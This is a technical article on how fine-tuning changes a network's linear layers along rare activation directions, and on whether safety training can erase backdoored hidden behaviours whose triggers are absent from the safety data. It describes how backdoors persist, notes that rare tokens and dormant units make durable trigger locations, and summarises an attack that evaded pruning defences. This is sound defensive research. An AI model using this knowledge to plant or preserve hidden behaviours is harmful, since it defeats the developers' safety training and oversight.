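# Activation covariance in large fine-tuning datasets: how much training changes a layer along rare directions

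## The exact claim and the point at which it stops applying

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that already works, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Developers of large language models use it to teach models to follow instructions and to make them safer. For safety, they train a model on examples of acceptable answers and refusals, and expect it to behave similarly on requests the examples do not cover. How well the training generalises depends partly on how it changed the network's weights. Most of those weights are in linear layers, which multiply a vector of numbers by a matrix. Training can greatly change a layer's output for some vectors while leaving its output for others unchanged.

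Which responses change, and by how much, depends on the vectors that the training data sent through the layer. The simplest result is about the responses that do not change at all. It is exact, takes a few lines to prove, and leads to an argument that safety training cannot affect a behaviour whose trigger never occurs in the safety data. But for nearly every direction, the result stops applying once the data contain more tokens than the layer has inputs. In a language model, ten answers of ordinary length can contain that many tokens.

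### How one token changes a linear layer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each linear layer receives a vector $x$, called the token's *activation* at that layer, and outputs $y = Wx$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. The layer's *width*, $d$, is the number of entries in $x$, often 4,096 in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

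Training compares the model's output with a target and condenses the mismatch into one number, the loss $L$. Backpropagation then works out, token by token, how the loss would respond to a small change in the layer's output. This derivative, $\delta = \partial L/\partial y$, is the *error signal*. To get from it to the weights, take the single weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$. Raising it by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises $y_i$ by $\epsilon x_j$ and leaves every other output alone, so the loss changes by $\epsilon\,\delta_i x_j$. Hence

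$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j, \qquad \text{or, for the whole matrix,} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta x^\top .$$

The matrix $\delta x^\top$ is an outer product, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector $x$. The error signal $\delta$ sets only the multiples, so changing the loss can't change the direction. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) derives the formula from a squared-error loss, where $\delta$ is the output minus the target, and notes that its form stays the same for batches, nonlinear units and cross-entropy losses. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) applies it to the matrices of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Over many tokens the gradient is a sum of such products, so each of its rows is a sum of multiples of the activations, which means that it lies in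 their *span*.

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient, times a learning rate $\eta$, at every step. Over a whole run the steps add up to

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{end}} - W_{\text{start}} = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \delta_t x_t^\top ,$$

where $t$ runs over every activation that passed through the layer during training. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, state this identity for any linear layer inside a deep network and trace its one-output version to work on the perceptron in the 1960s. Now multiply by a direction $u$:

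$$\Delta W u = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \delta_t\, (x_t \cdot u).$$

If $u$ is orthogonal to every $x_t$, every term is zero, and the trained layer responds to $u$ exactly as it did before training. The directions with this property form the *exact null space* of the training activations.

A layer with three inputs and one output is small enough to check this by hand. Its starting weights are $(1, 0, 2)$, the learning rate is 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. The layer trains on two activations, one step each. The vector $u = (1, -1, 1)$ is orthogonal to both, and is not scaled to unit length here so that the numbers stay whole.

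| Step | Activation | Output | Target | $\delta$ | Weights afterwards | Response to $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | (1, 0, 2) | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −2 | (2, 1, 2) | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | (2, 0, 1) | 3 |

All three weights moved at some point, but the response to $u$ stayed at 3 throughout. The guarantee covers only the part of an input that lies along $u$. For example, the input $(2, 0, 1)$ is the first training activation plus $u$. The layer's output for it rose from 4 to 5, and all of that change came from the training activation.

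### The argument about hidden behaviour

A *hidden behaviour* is one that a model shows only under some condition, called the trigger, that is absent from the fine-tuning data. An attacker may have planted it, in which case it is usually called a backdoor. Suppose that the trigger adds a component along a fixed direction $u$, its *feature direction*, to the model's activations. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which proposes removing backdoors by editing weights, gives some support for this assumption. It builds backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct and projects the activations of triggered and untriggered prompts onto a single "backdoor direction".

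If nothing in the safety data has a component along $u$, the formula gives $\Delta W u = 0$, so the layer's response to the trigger stays the same however long training lasts and however low the loss falls.

A forerunner of this argument appears in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), a study of image and speech classifiers. They reproduced three published backdoor attacks, one of which made a face-recognition network identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. For the face and speech attacks, they confirmed an earlier finding that triggered inputs activate units that output zero on clean inputs. If a unit outputs zero on all the clean data, the weights that read from it get no gradient through it, so fine-tuning on clean data does not train those weights. Deleting the most dormant units, by contrast, cut the attack's success rate from 99% to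 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. They then built an attack that evaded this defence by forcing clean and triggered inputs to use the same units. A hidden behaviour can therefore depend on directions absent from the clean data, but it doesn't have to, and an attacker who expects pruning has a reason to put it elsewhere.

A response that training never touched can still be harmful. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves this in a simple case, a network with one hidden layer trained on data that leave $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions unused. The first-layer weights along the unused dimensions keep their random starting values, and with high probability the gradient of the output in those directions is at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$, where $k$ of the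 $m$ hidden units are active. With half the units active and half the dimensions unused, this bound is about 0.35, whatever the size of the network. Under further conditions, a small change to the input along the unused dimensions flips the network's classification. The leftover weights in this proof are random, whereas in a model with a hidden behaviour they are the ones that earlier training set to produce that behaviour.

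*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest statement of the claim for fine-tuning. It models a linear feature extractor followed by a linear "head" that turns features into an answer, and shows that the gradient for the extractor, multiplied by any $u$ orthogonal to the training span, is zero. The model's overall behaviour can still change, because the head keeps adjusting to the features that did move and then produces wrong outputs from those that did not. In experiments with deep image networks on ten shifted test sets, full fine-tuning scored 2 percentage points higher than training the head alone on familiar data, but 7 points lower on unfamiliar data. A hidden behaviour may likewise change even if one layer's response stays fixed, because later layers may no longer turn that response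 into the old output.

### What the proof assumes

Fine-tuning runs break most of the conditions behind $\Delta W u = 0$. The result requires plain gradient descent, but most runs use Adam, which rescales each weight's update by its own factor and can move the overall update out of the span of the training activations. It also requires that there be no weight decay, which multiplies the entire matrix by a number slightly below one at each step and so shrinks the response to $u$ regardless of the data. Melamed and colleagues make use of this shrinkage. In their setting, a large enough penalty on the size of the weights makes the network markedly less sensitive along the unused dimensions.

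The claim also requires training to update $W$ directly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common form of fine-tuning, instead freezes $W$ and adds the product $BA$ of two thin trainable matrices. In the standard set-up, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts at random values $A_0$. Gradient descent changes $A$ only within the span of the activations, so if $u$ is orthogonal to that span, $Au$ stays equal to $A_0u$. By the end of training, the response to $u$ has shifted by $BA_0u$, which is generally not zero. A LoRA run can therefore change a layer's response along a direction that its data never contained, by an amount that depends on the random initialization.

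The sum for $\Delta W$ also requires each activation as it was at its own training step. Only a network's first layer receives the same vectors throughout training. In later layers, the same token arrives as a slightly different vector on each pass because the layers below are training too. The identity that Irie and colleagues give remains exact if the list of activations includes every version, but the null space can't be computed from activations recorded once, before training. If the earlier layers change so that the trigger produces some other direction $u'$, the guarantee about $u$ does not cover the response to $u'$.

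### Counting tokens

Even with all of these conditions in place, the claim needs a direction that is orthogonal to every activation in the training run. Put the activations side by side as the columns of a matrix. The number of dimensions that they span is the rank of this matrix, and a rank never exceeds the smaller of a matrix's two sides. With $N$ distinct activations in a layer of width $d$,

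$$\text{dimensions of the span} \le \min(N, d), \qquad \text{dimensions of the exact null space} \ge d - \min(N, d).$$

Each token in a training example has its own activation and error signal, so $N$ counts tokens rather than examples. Counting a hundred examples as a hundred vectors would leave at least 3,996 of 4,096 directions untouched and make the argument about hidden behaviour look very strong. But ten responses of 500 tokens supply 5,000 vectors, more than the 4,096 needed to span the space, so the lower bound on the null space is already zero. Ten thousand such responses supply five million vectors, about 1,200 per dimension. Prompt tokens mostly count too, even where the loss skips them. Later tokens attend to them, so an error signal flows back to them in all but the last part of the network.

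The bound allows the rank to be lower than $\min(N, d)$, so a null space could in principle remain even when $N$ reaches $d$. This would require all the activations to lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace, and a tiny deviation on a single token adds a dimension. In the middle of a transformer, each activation depends on the whole preceding text, so two occurrences of the same word give different vectors, and exact confinement would need a structural cause. In many models, however, the first attention layer receives only the normalised embedding of the current token, so a thousand occurrences of "the" count as a single vector, apart from any change to the embedding during training. A few thousand tokens of text can easily contain fewer than 4,096 different ones, so the exact claim holds for longer in that layer than in higher ones. It also holds somewhat longer in wide layers. The last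 matrix in a transformer's feed-forward block often has about four times as many inputs as the others, which raises the number of 500-token responses needed to reach $d$ from nine to 33. Neither exception makes much difference for a fine-tuning set of realistic size.

The theorems above do not contradict this, because each assumes that the training data leaves some directions unused. Kumar and colleagues require the dimension of the training span to be smaller than the input dimension by more than the number of features, and give 5,000 against 10,000 as an illustration. The result about flipped classifications in Melamed's paper needs at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$ unused dimensions, which is about 3,700 even with only ten hidden units and $d = 4{,}096$. In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) study a learner that solves a series of linear regression problems without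 forgetting. Its freedom to learn something new lies in the null space of the data it has met so far. When a dataset has full column rank, meaning that it spans every input dimension, the solution is unique and no freedom is left. They set that case aside as trivial, but it is the normal case for a language model layer and a large fine-tuning set.

### Null directions that survive any amount of data

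A few directions stay exactly null at every data size because the architecture keeps them at zero. The dormant units that Liu and colleagues describe are one source. If a unit outputs zero on every training token, its coordinate is zero in every activation that enters the next layer, and the matching column of the next weight matrix never changes. If the unit is a ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input and has zero slope there, the weights that lead into it also receive no gradient. A hidden behaviour that relies on such units can survive training on any amount of clean data, as long as the units output zero on all of it. Many current language models have replaced the ReLU with smooth functions whose output is seldom exactly zero, so a unit that seems dormant in these models usually still has a small output.

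The same applies to the embeddings of unused tokens. An embedding table is a linear layer whose input has a one in the current token's position and zeros elsewhere. A token that never occurs in the fine-tuning data always has a zero in its position, so its row of the table doesn't change, which makes a rare token a durable place for a trigger. A common design reuses the table at the output to score every candidate for the next token. The rows of unused tokens then change too, because the loss affects every candidate's score at each step.

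Layer normalisation creates a less useful kind of null direction. Before a vector enters many linear layers, this operation subtracts the mean of its coordinates and rescales it, so the result is orthogonal to the all-ones vector for every token and every dataset. The operation then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The gain tilts the null direction, and the bias generally gives the activations a constant component along it, so exact orthogonality holds only before this step. No hidden behaviour can use the direction, because normalisation removes it from triggered inputs as well as all others. Many recent models use a variant that rescales without subtracting the mean, so they don't have this null direction.

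### From whether to how much

Outside these special cases, a large dataset leaves no null directions for the exact claim to apply to, but training may still have changed the layer very little along some directions. If the three-input layer, with its weights at $(2, 0, 1)$, takes one more training step on the activation $(1, 1, 0.01)$ with an error signal of 1, the three activations together span the whole space, so no null direction remains. But the new activation is almost the same as the first, so the step lowers the response to the first activation from 2 to 1 and the response to $u$ only from 3 to 2.995.

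The rank count now treats $u$ as seen, although the layer's response along $u$ has hardly changed in practice. A thousand more tokens like this one would change it by 5, more than the entire original response, if their error signals stayed at 1. The rank does not distinguish these cases, because it counts a component of 0.01 the same as a component of 10. Methods that have to work on real data already treat the matter as one of degree. Saha and colleagues, for example, preserve a network's old skills by keeping new updates away from the leading directions in the old data, up to a chosen share of the activations' total energy, and treat the remaining directions as free. Similarly, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that whether hidden behaviours survive or are removed is sensitive to the optimiser, the choice of model and other settings. Since the change along $u$ is no longer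 zero, the question for a given fine-tuning run and rare feature is how large that change is.

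## Restating the claim with the second-moment matrix

The rank does not measure how large each activation's component along $u$ is. The average squared component over the dataset reflects these sizes and is enough to bound how far training can move the layer's response to $u$.

### The second-moment matrix

For $N$ training tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the *second-moment matrix* is

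$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} x_t x_t^\top .$$

It has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. For a direction $u$ of unit length,

$$u^\top C u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (x_t \cdot u)^2 ,$$

which is the average squared component of the activations along $u$, or the *second moment along* $u$. The layer with three inputs had trained on $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,1,0.01)$. Along $(1,1,0)$, scaled to unit length, their second moment is 1.5. Along $(1,-1,1)$, scaled in the same way, it is about 0.00001.

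Many papers call $C$ the uncentred covariance. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey of methods for storing a model's weights at low precision, calls it the "(uncentered) activation second-moment matrix". An ordinary covariance subtracts the mean activation first, which would give the wrong answer here because the layer multiplies the whole activation, including its mean. If every token had a component of exactly 3 along $u$, the variance along $u$ would be zero, but the second moment would be 9 and every token would contribute to the gradient along $u$.

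Since $C$ is symmetric, it has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the second moment along its eigenvector, so none is negative. Their sum is the mean squared length of the activations. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is the *spectrum*.

### An upper limit on the change

Training code usually averages the loss over the tokens in a step. One step of plain gradient descent on $N$ tokens then gives

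$$\Delta W u = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \delta_t\,(x_t\cdot u).$$

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality adds that the average product of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their root-mean-squares. Applied to the lists $\|\delta_t\|$ and $|x_t\cdot u|$, it gives

$$\|\Delta W u\| \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\|\delta_t\|\,|x_t\cdot u| \;\le\; \eta\,\delta_{\text{rms}}\sqrt{u^\top C u}\,, \qquad \delta_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\|\delta_t\|^2}\,.$$

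If $u^\top C u = 0$, the right-hand side is zero and the response to $u$ can't change. Since $u^\top C u$ is an average of squares, it is zero exactly when $u$ is orthogonal to all the activations. The exact claim is therefore a special case of the bound, and the bound needs the same conditions.

The same argument applies to a run of $T$ steps at a constant learning rate. The limit becomes $\eta T \delta_{\text{rms}}\sqrt{u^\top C u}$, where the averages in $\delta_{\text{rms}}$ and $C$ are over every token of every step, and $C$ uses the activations the layer received at each step.

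Because of the square root, this bound shrinks more slowly than the second moment. A direction with a millionth of another's second moment still has a thousandth of its bound. To reach the bound, the error signals would all have to lie along one line in the output space, each proportional to its token's component along $u$. The layer's entire remaining error would then have to concern $u$, which is unlikely for a rare feature in a large dataset.

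### Least squares, one eigenvector at a time

For a layer trained with squared error on fixed inputs, the whole course of training has an exact solution. Let the loss be half the squared difference between $Wx$ and a target $y$, averaged over the tokens, and let $W^*$ be weights that minimise it. The gradient is the average of $(Wx-y)x^\top$. It vanishes at $W^*$, so it equals $(W-W^*)C$, and each step gives

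$$W_{t+1}-W^* = (W_t-W^*)(I-\eta C).$$

Multiplying by an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ turns the matrix into a number:

$$(W_t-W^*)\,v = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,(W_0-W^*)\,v .$$

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) derives this for a layer with one output that starts from zero weights. While $\eta\lambda$ is well below 1, the share of the distance covered after $t$ steps, $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$, is close to $1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. When $\eta\lambda t$ is also small, the share is roughly $\eta\lambda t$. A direction with half the second moment therefore needs about twice as many steps to cover the same share.

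Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solve the same problem in continuous time. Their "frozen subspace", where $\lambda = 0$, is the exact null space. Along directions with small positive eigenvalues, learning takes time proportional to $1/\lambda$.

Suppose $C$ has eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and training runs for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.005. Along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 0.005 = 0.995$, so after training the error is $0.995^{1000} \approx 0.0067$ times its initial value.

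| Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | $\eta\lambda t$ | Error remaining | Distance covered | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | less than $10^{-300}$ | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | about $5\times10^{-23}$ | 100% | 14 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 139 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.606 | 39.4% | 1,386 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.951 | 4.9% | 13,863 |

All five directions lie in the span, but the layer has covered little of the distance along the one with eigenvalue 0.01. After 100,000 steps it would have covered 99.3% of the distance there too, so whether a direction is nearly untouched depends on the length of the run as well as on the data. Directions are nearly untouched when their eigenvalues are well below $1/(\eta t)$, which is 0.2 here, though any exact cut-off is a matter of choice.

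The training loss is a poor guide to how far the layer still has to move along rare directions. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, write the loss above its minimum as half the sum, over the eigenvectors, of $\lambda(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}$ times the squared starting distance. If all five distances start at 1, this loss falls from 55.6 to 0.023, a drop of 99.96%. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the directions with eigenvalues 0.1 and 0.01, but they contributed so little to the initial loss that the total barely reflects the distance left along them.

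A developer also cannot raise the learning rate enough for the rare directions to catch up. Once $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, the factor for the top direction is below $-1$ and the weights there diverge. Therefore $\eta\lambda t$ can be at most $2t\lambda/\lambda_{\max}$. In the example, even with a learning rate at the limit of 0.02, training would cover only 18% of the distance along the last direction in 1,000 steps. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, start from this kind of cap to explain when Muon, an optimiser that evens out the gradient across directions, should beat gradient descent.

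The ordering in the table does not hold for learning rates between $1/\lambda_{\max}$ and $2/\lambda_{\max}$. As *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) points out, the weights then oscillate along the top eigenvector. At $\eta = 0.0199$, each step multiplies the error along the eigenvalue-100 direction by $-0.99$ and the error along the eigenvalue-1 direction by 0.98, so the error shrinks more slowly along the direction with more activation energy.

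If the learning rate changes during the run, the power $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ becomes a product of factors $1-\eta_j\lambda$, one for each step, as in *The Step Decay Schedule* (2019). For small eigenvalues, only the sum of the learning rates matters. A schedule that falls linearly from 0.005 to zero over 1,000 steps moves the rare directions about as far as 500 steps at a constant 0.005.

### Learning by modes in deeper linear networks

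This kind of analysis entered deep learning mainly through Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. The single-layer calculation is older, and Advani and Saxe cite work on it from around 1990. Saxe and colleagues added a solution for networks with hidden layers but no nonlinear units. They split the task into *modes*, each linking one input direction to one output direction, and found starting weights from which the network learns each mode independently of the others.

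Their main solution assumes whitened inputs, for which every eigenvalue of $C$ is the same. Differences in speed then come only from the strength $s$ of the correlation between a mode's input and its output, and the learning time is proportional to $1/s$. An appendix allows unequal eigenvalues, as long as the directions along which the inputs vary coincide with the directions that the task uses. For a network with two weight matrices, let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of one mode in each, and let $w^*$ be the target for their product. Their equations then imply

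$$\frac{d(ab)}{dt} \;\propto\; (a^2+b^2)\,\lambda\,(w^*-ab).$$

The term $\lambda(w^*-ab)$ is the single-layer rule. The factor $a^2+b^2$ comes from having two layers, each of which passes gradient to the other in proportion to its own weights. A mode that starts near zero therefore has a long plateau and then a rapid rise. If a hidden behaviour already has sizeable weights in both layers when fine-tuning starts, its mode has no plateau, and only a small $\lambda$ still protects it.

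Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear (tanh) network on a small task with 32 inputs and found that its learning curves resembled the linear solution, although they warn that the match probably depends on the task. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) studies two-layer linear networks whose input covariance has unequal eigenvalues. When the weights start small, they first grow along the target weights multiplied by the covariance matrix, so from the beginning training favours directions with more activation energy.

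### Why the bound has a square root

In least squares, the gradient along an eigenvector is proportional to its eigenvalue $\lambda$, but the general bound is proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$. They differ because the error signal comes from different sources.

With squared error, $\delta_t$ is the output minus the target. If the weights are wrong only along $v$, the error on token $t$ is $(x_t\cdot v)(W-W^*)v$, which is small when $x_t\cdot v$ is small. The gradient multiplies this error by $x_t\cdot v$ again, and the average of $(x_t\cdot v)^2$ over tokens is $\lambda$. The bound has only one such factor because it also allows for error signals with other causes, which can be large even where the activation has little component along $u$.

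Advani and Saxe give both scalings in one equation. Their training targets come from a "teacher" network plus random noise. Training pulls the weight along each eigenvector towards the teacher's weight in proportion to $\lambda$, and the noise pushes it in proportion to $\sqrt\lambda$. Their matrix is a sum over examples. When the matrix is an average, as it is here, the noise term is also divided by $\sqrt N$, because errors unrelated to the activations mostly cancel. For five million tokens, the noise term is then about 2,200 times smaller than the bound would allow for errors of that size.

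Small batches cancel less of the noise. In *The Step Decay Schedule*, each single-example step adds $\eta^2\lambda\sigma^2$ to the variance of the weight along an eigenvector, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and later steps shrink the variance added by earlier ones. With $\sigma = 1$, the weight along the example's direction with eigenvalue 0.01 would drift by about 0.016 over 1,000 steps. Training toward a target one unit away would move it by 0.049, and the bound for a root-mean-square error of 1 would allow 0.5. So noise may cause a fair amount of the movement along a rare direction, but far less than the bound allows.

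Repeating a small dataset many times is riskier. Advani and Saxe show that directions with small eigenvalues are the slowest to learn and end up overfitting the most. The push from noise grows as $\sqrt\lambda$, but the pull that eventually balances it grows as $\lambda$, so the weights settle at a distance from the teacher's proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. With enough passes, the quirks of a few tokens can move the layer a long way along a rare direction.

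### Rare features

Now let $u$ be the direction of a feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of the tokens. When it fires, the activation has a component $a$ along $u$, and otherwise the component is zero. The second moment along $u$ is then $pa^2$. The average gradient along $u$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\delta_t\,(x_t\cdot u) = p\,a\,\bar\delta_{\text{fire}}\,,$$

where $\bar\delta_{\text{fire}}$ is the mean error signal on the tokens where the feature fires.

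A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 with size 10 has a second moment of 0.01. One step changes the response to $u$ by $0.001\,\eta\,\bar\delta_{\text{fire}}$, whereas the bound is $0.1\,\eta\,\delta_{\text{rms}}$. If the error signals on those tokens agree and are of typical size for the dataset, the bound is 100 times too high. It would be exact if every other token had zero error.

A feature that is present on every token with size 0.1 has the same second moment, 0.01, but its average gradient is $0.1\,\bar\delta_{\text{fire}}$, which is 100 times larger for the same error signal. On a token where a feature fires, however, the layer's output changes by $a$ times the change in the response to $u$. One step therefore changes the output by $\eta\,p\,a^2\,\bar\delta_{\text{fire}}$ in magnitude, which is $0.01\,\eta\,\bar\delta_{\text{fire}}$ for both features. The second moment is thus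 the right summary of frequency and size for judging what happens to the output when a feature is present.

This is easy to see in the linear model Kunstner and Bach study, which predicts the next word from the current one. Its input has the same form as an embedding table's, so $a = 1$ and each eigenvalue is the frequency of a word. In ordinary text, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$th most frequent word is $1/k$ as common as the most frequent one. With a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, each step multiplies the error for word $k$ by $1-1/k$. Halving the error takes about 22,000 steps for the 32,000th word and seven for the tenth.

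Kunstner and Bach prove that the number of steps needed to reach a small relative error over the whole vocabulary grows almost in proportion to the number of words, and they confirm the prediction on web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) study rare words that the model has to predict. Under gradient descent, the loss on those words falls more slowly than the loss on common ones. They reproduce the effect in transformers, image networks and linear models, and find Adam less sensitive to it.

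### Directions that mix eigenvectors

A feature direction is rarely an eigenvector of $C$. Any $u$ of unit length is a sum of eigenvectors, $u = \sum_i c_i v_i$ with $c_i = u\cdot v_i$, and its second moment is $\sum_i c_i^2\lambda_i$. In least squares, the change in the response to $u$ after $t$ steps is

$$(W_t-W_0)\,u = \sum_i c_i\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\right](W^*-W_0)\,v_i .$$

Inserting $u^\top C u$ in place of $\lambda$ in the single-eigenvector formula can be badly misleading, because each part of $u$ moves at its own speed. Suppose that 1% of the squared length of $u$ lies along the direction with eigenvalue 100 in the example and 99% along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01, so that its coefficients are 0.1 and 0.995. The second moment along $u$ is about 1.01, and an eigenvector with that eigenvalue would have covered over 99% of its distance after 1,000 steps. In the same number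 of steps, training finishes the part of $u$ along the first direction but covers only 4.9% of the distance for the part along the second. If the two starting errors have unit length and are perpendicular in the output space, the response to $u$ is still 95% as far from the target as it was at the start.

When a rare feature overlaps slightly with common ones, almost all its second moment can come from the overlap. A reader who knows only the second moment would then conclude that training had changed the layer along the rare feature, when most of the change was along the common ones. Projecting $u$ onto the eigenvectors of $C$ avoids this mistake and takes little computation once the eigenvectors are known.

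### The effect on trigger inputs

An actual input that contains a trigger has components along many directions. For a set of $M$ trigger activations with second-moment matrix $C_{\text{trigger}}$, the average squared change in the layer's output is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|\Delta W x_j\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\, C_{\text{trigger}}\,\Delta W^\top\right).$$

This holds because $\|\Delta W x\|^2$ is the trace of $\Delta W x x^\top \Delta W^\top$, and the average can move inside the trace. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *QuIP*, use the same formula to compress language models to two bits per weight. They round each weight matrix so that the trace, computed on a sample of inputs, stays small. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* notes that the formula is exact on the sample inputs if only the weights change. In fine-tuning, the layers below usually change as well, so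 the formula measures only the effect of this layer's new weights on the old activations.

The estimate for a fine-tuning run involves two second-moment matrices. The one from the fine-tuning data determines how far $\Delta W$ moves along each direction, and the one from the trigger inputs determines how much that movement changes the layer's output on those inputs. Suppose that, in the five-eigenvalue example, the trigger inputs have uncorrelated components along two directions, with a mean square of 1 along the direction with eigenvalue 100 and 100 along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01, and that every starting distance is 1. After 1,000 steps, the average squared change in the output is $1\times 1^2 + 100\times 0.049^2$, or about 1.24. The rare direction contributes 0.24 of this, compared with the 100 it would contribute if training were completed.

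Most of the total in this example comes from the common direction, which prompts without a trigger would also contain. To isolate the trigger's effect, one can pair each triggered prompt with the same prompt minus the trigger, subtract their activations at matching tokens, and build $C_{\text{trigger}}$ from the differences. The trace then measures the change in the layer's response to the trigger itself. If the differences lay entirely along the rare direction, the trace would be 0.24, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.49, compared with 10 for completed training. Training that is only "5% of the way" can therefore still change the output visibly when the trigger's component is large.

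### When the error signal fades

A small bound rules out a large change, but the change can also be small when the bound is large, because the error signals may be small or may cancel. In language models, these signals often shrink quickly during training. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. For the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, the error signal is each token's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. Once the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999, no entry of this signal exceeds 0.001 in size, and the error signals passed to the layers below are correspondingly small.

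A two-way choice shows how this alters the rates. Let each training token contain one feature, let that feature always call for the same answer, and let $z$ be the score for that answer, so that its probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the limit of small steps, $z$ grows at the rate $\eta\lambda/(1+e^z)$, where $\lambda = pa^2$ as before. The solution is

$$z + e^{z} = \eta\lambda t + z_0 + e^{z_0}.$$

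The outcome still depends on the product $\eta\lambda t$, but differently. For a model that starts undecided, with $z_0 = 0$, the five values in the table (500, 50, 5, 0.5 and 0.05) give probabilities of 99.8%, 97.9%, 82%, 56% and 50.6% to the right answer. Along rare directions, movement is proportional to $\lambda$, as in least squares. Along common directions, a tenfold increase in $\lambda$ adds only about 2.3 to the score.

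How much training changes the score depends on the starting score $z_0$ as much as on the second moment. With $\eta\lambda t = 5$, training raises the score of an undecided model ($z_0 = 0$) by 1.5, while it raises the score of a model that already gives the right answer 99.3% of the time ($z_0 = 5$) by only 0.03. Training on safety data that consists mostly of refusals the model would already give could therefore leave even common directions almost unchanged.

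This loss has no final target for the weights to approach, so "distance covered" loses its meaning. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyse data that some setting of the weights classifies without error. The loss then approaches its lowest value only as the weights grow without limit, and the direction of the weights converges extremely slowly. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that in simple linear models this convergence is faster with aggressive step sizes, which compensate for the "rapidly vanishing gradients". Fine-tuning schedules, however, more often lower the learning rate towards the end.

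The error signal fades last on tokens that training has hardly affected, so late in a run, most of the remaining error may be on rare tokens. For a rare feature, the dataset-wide $\delta_{\text{rms}}$ can be far below the error on the tokens where the feature fires. The bound still holds because the average includes those tokens, but a realistic estimate needs $\bar\delta_{\text{fire}}$, measured on the tokens that have a component along $u$.

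## Measuring the activation spectrum of a fine-tuning set

Computing $C$ for a real run takes one forward pass over the fine-tuning data, with a hook (a short piece of code that copies a layer's input) on each weight matrix you want to measure. The arithmetic is simple, and most wrong results come from recording the wrong vectors or too few of them.

### Which vectors to record

The weight matrices in a transformer block don't all receive the same input. In the standard block described by Davis and Drusvyatskiy, the query, key and value matrices receive the hidden state after the first normalisation, the first MLP matrix receives the hidden state after the second normalisation, and the last MLP matrix receives the output of the non-linearity. The attention output projection receives the combined output of the attention heads, so that is the vector to record for its $C$. Davis and Drusvyatskiy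 use the normalised hidden state instead, which is enough for their inequality.

The hidden state that passes from block to block is the easiest vector to extract, but it is not the input to any of these matrices, because it is normalised first. Normalisation changes how much each token counts. A token whose hidden state is ten times as long as another's has 100 times the weight in $C$ if $C$ is built from raw hidden states, and the same weight if it is built from normalised ones. RMS normalisation rescales every vector to a squared length of $d$ without subtracting a mean, so a useful check on the code is that the eigenvalues of $C$ average 1 before the learned gain is applied. The hook for the measurement itself has to sit after the gain.

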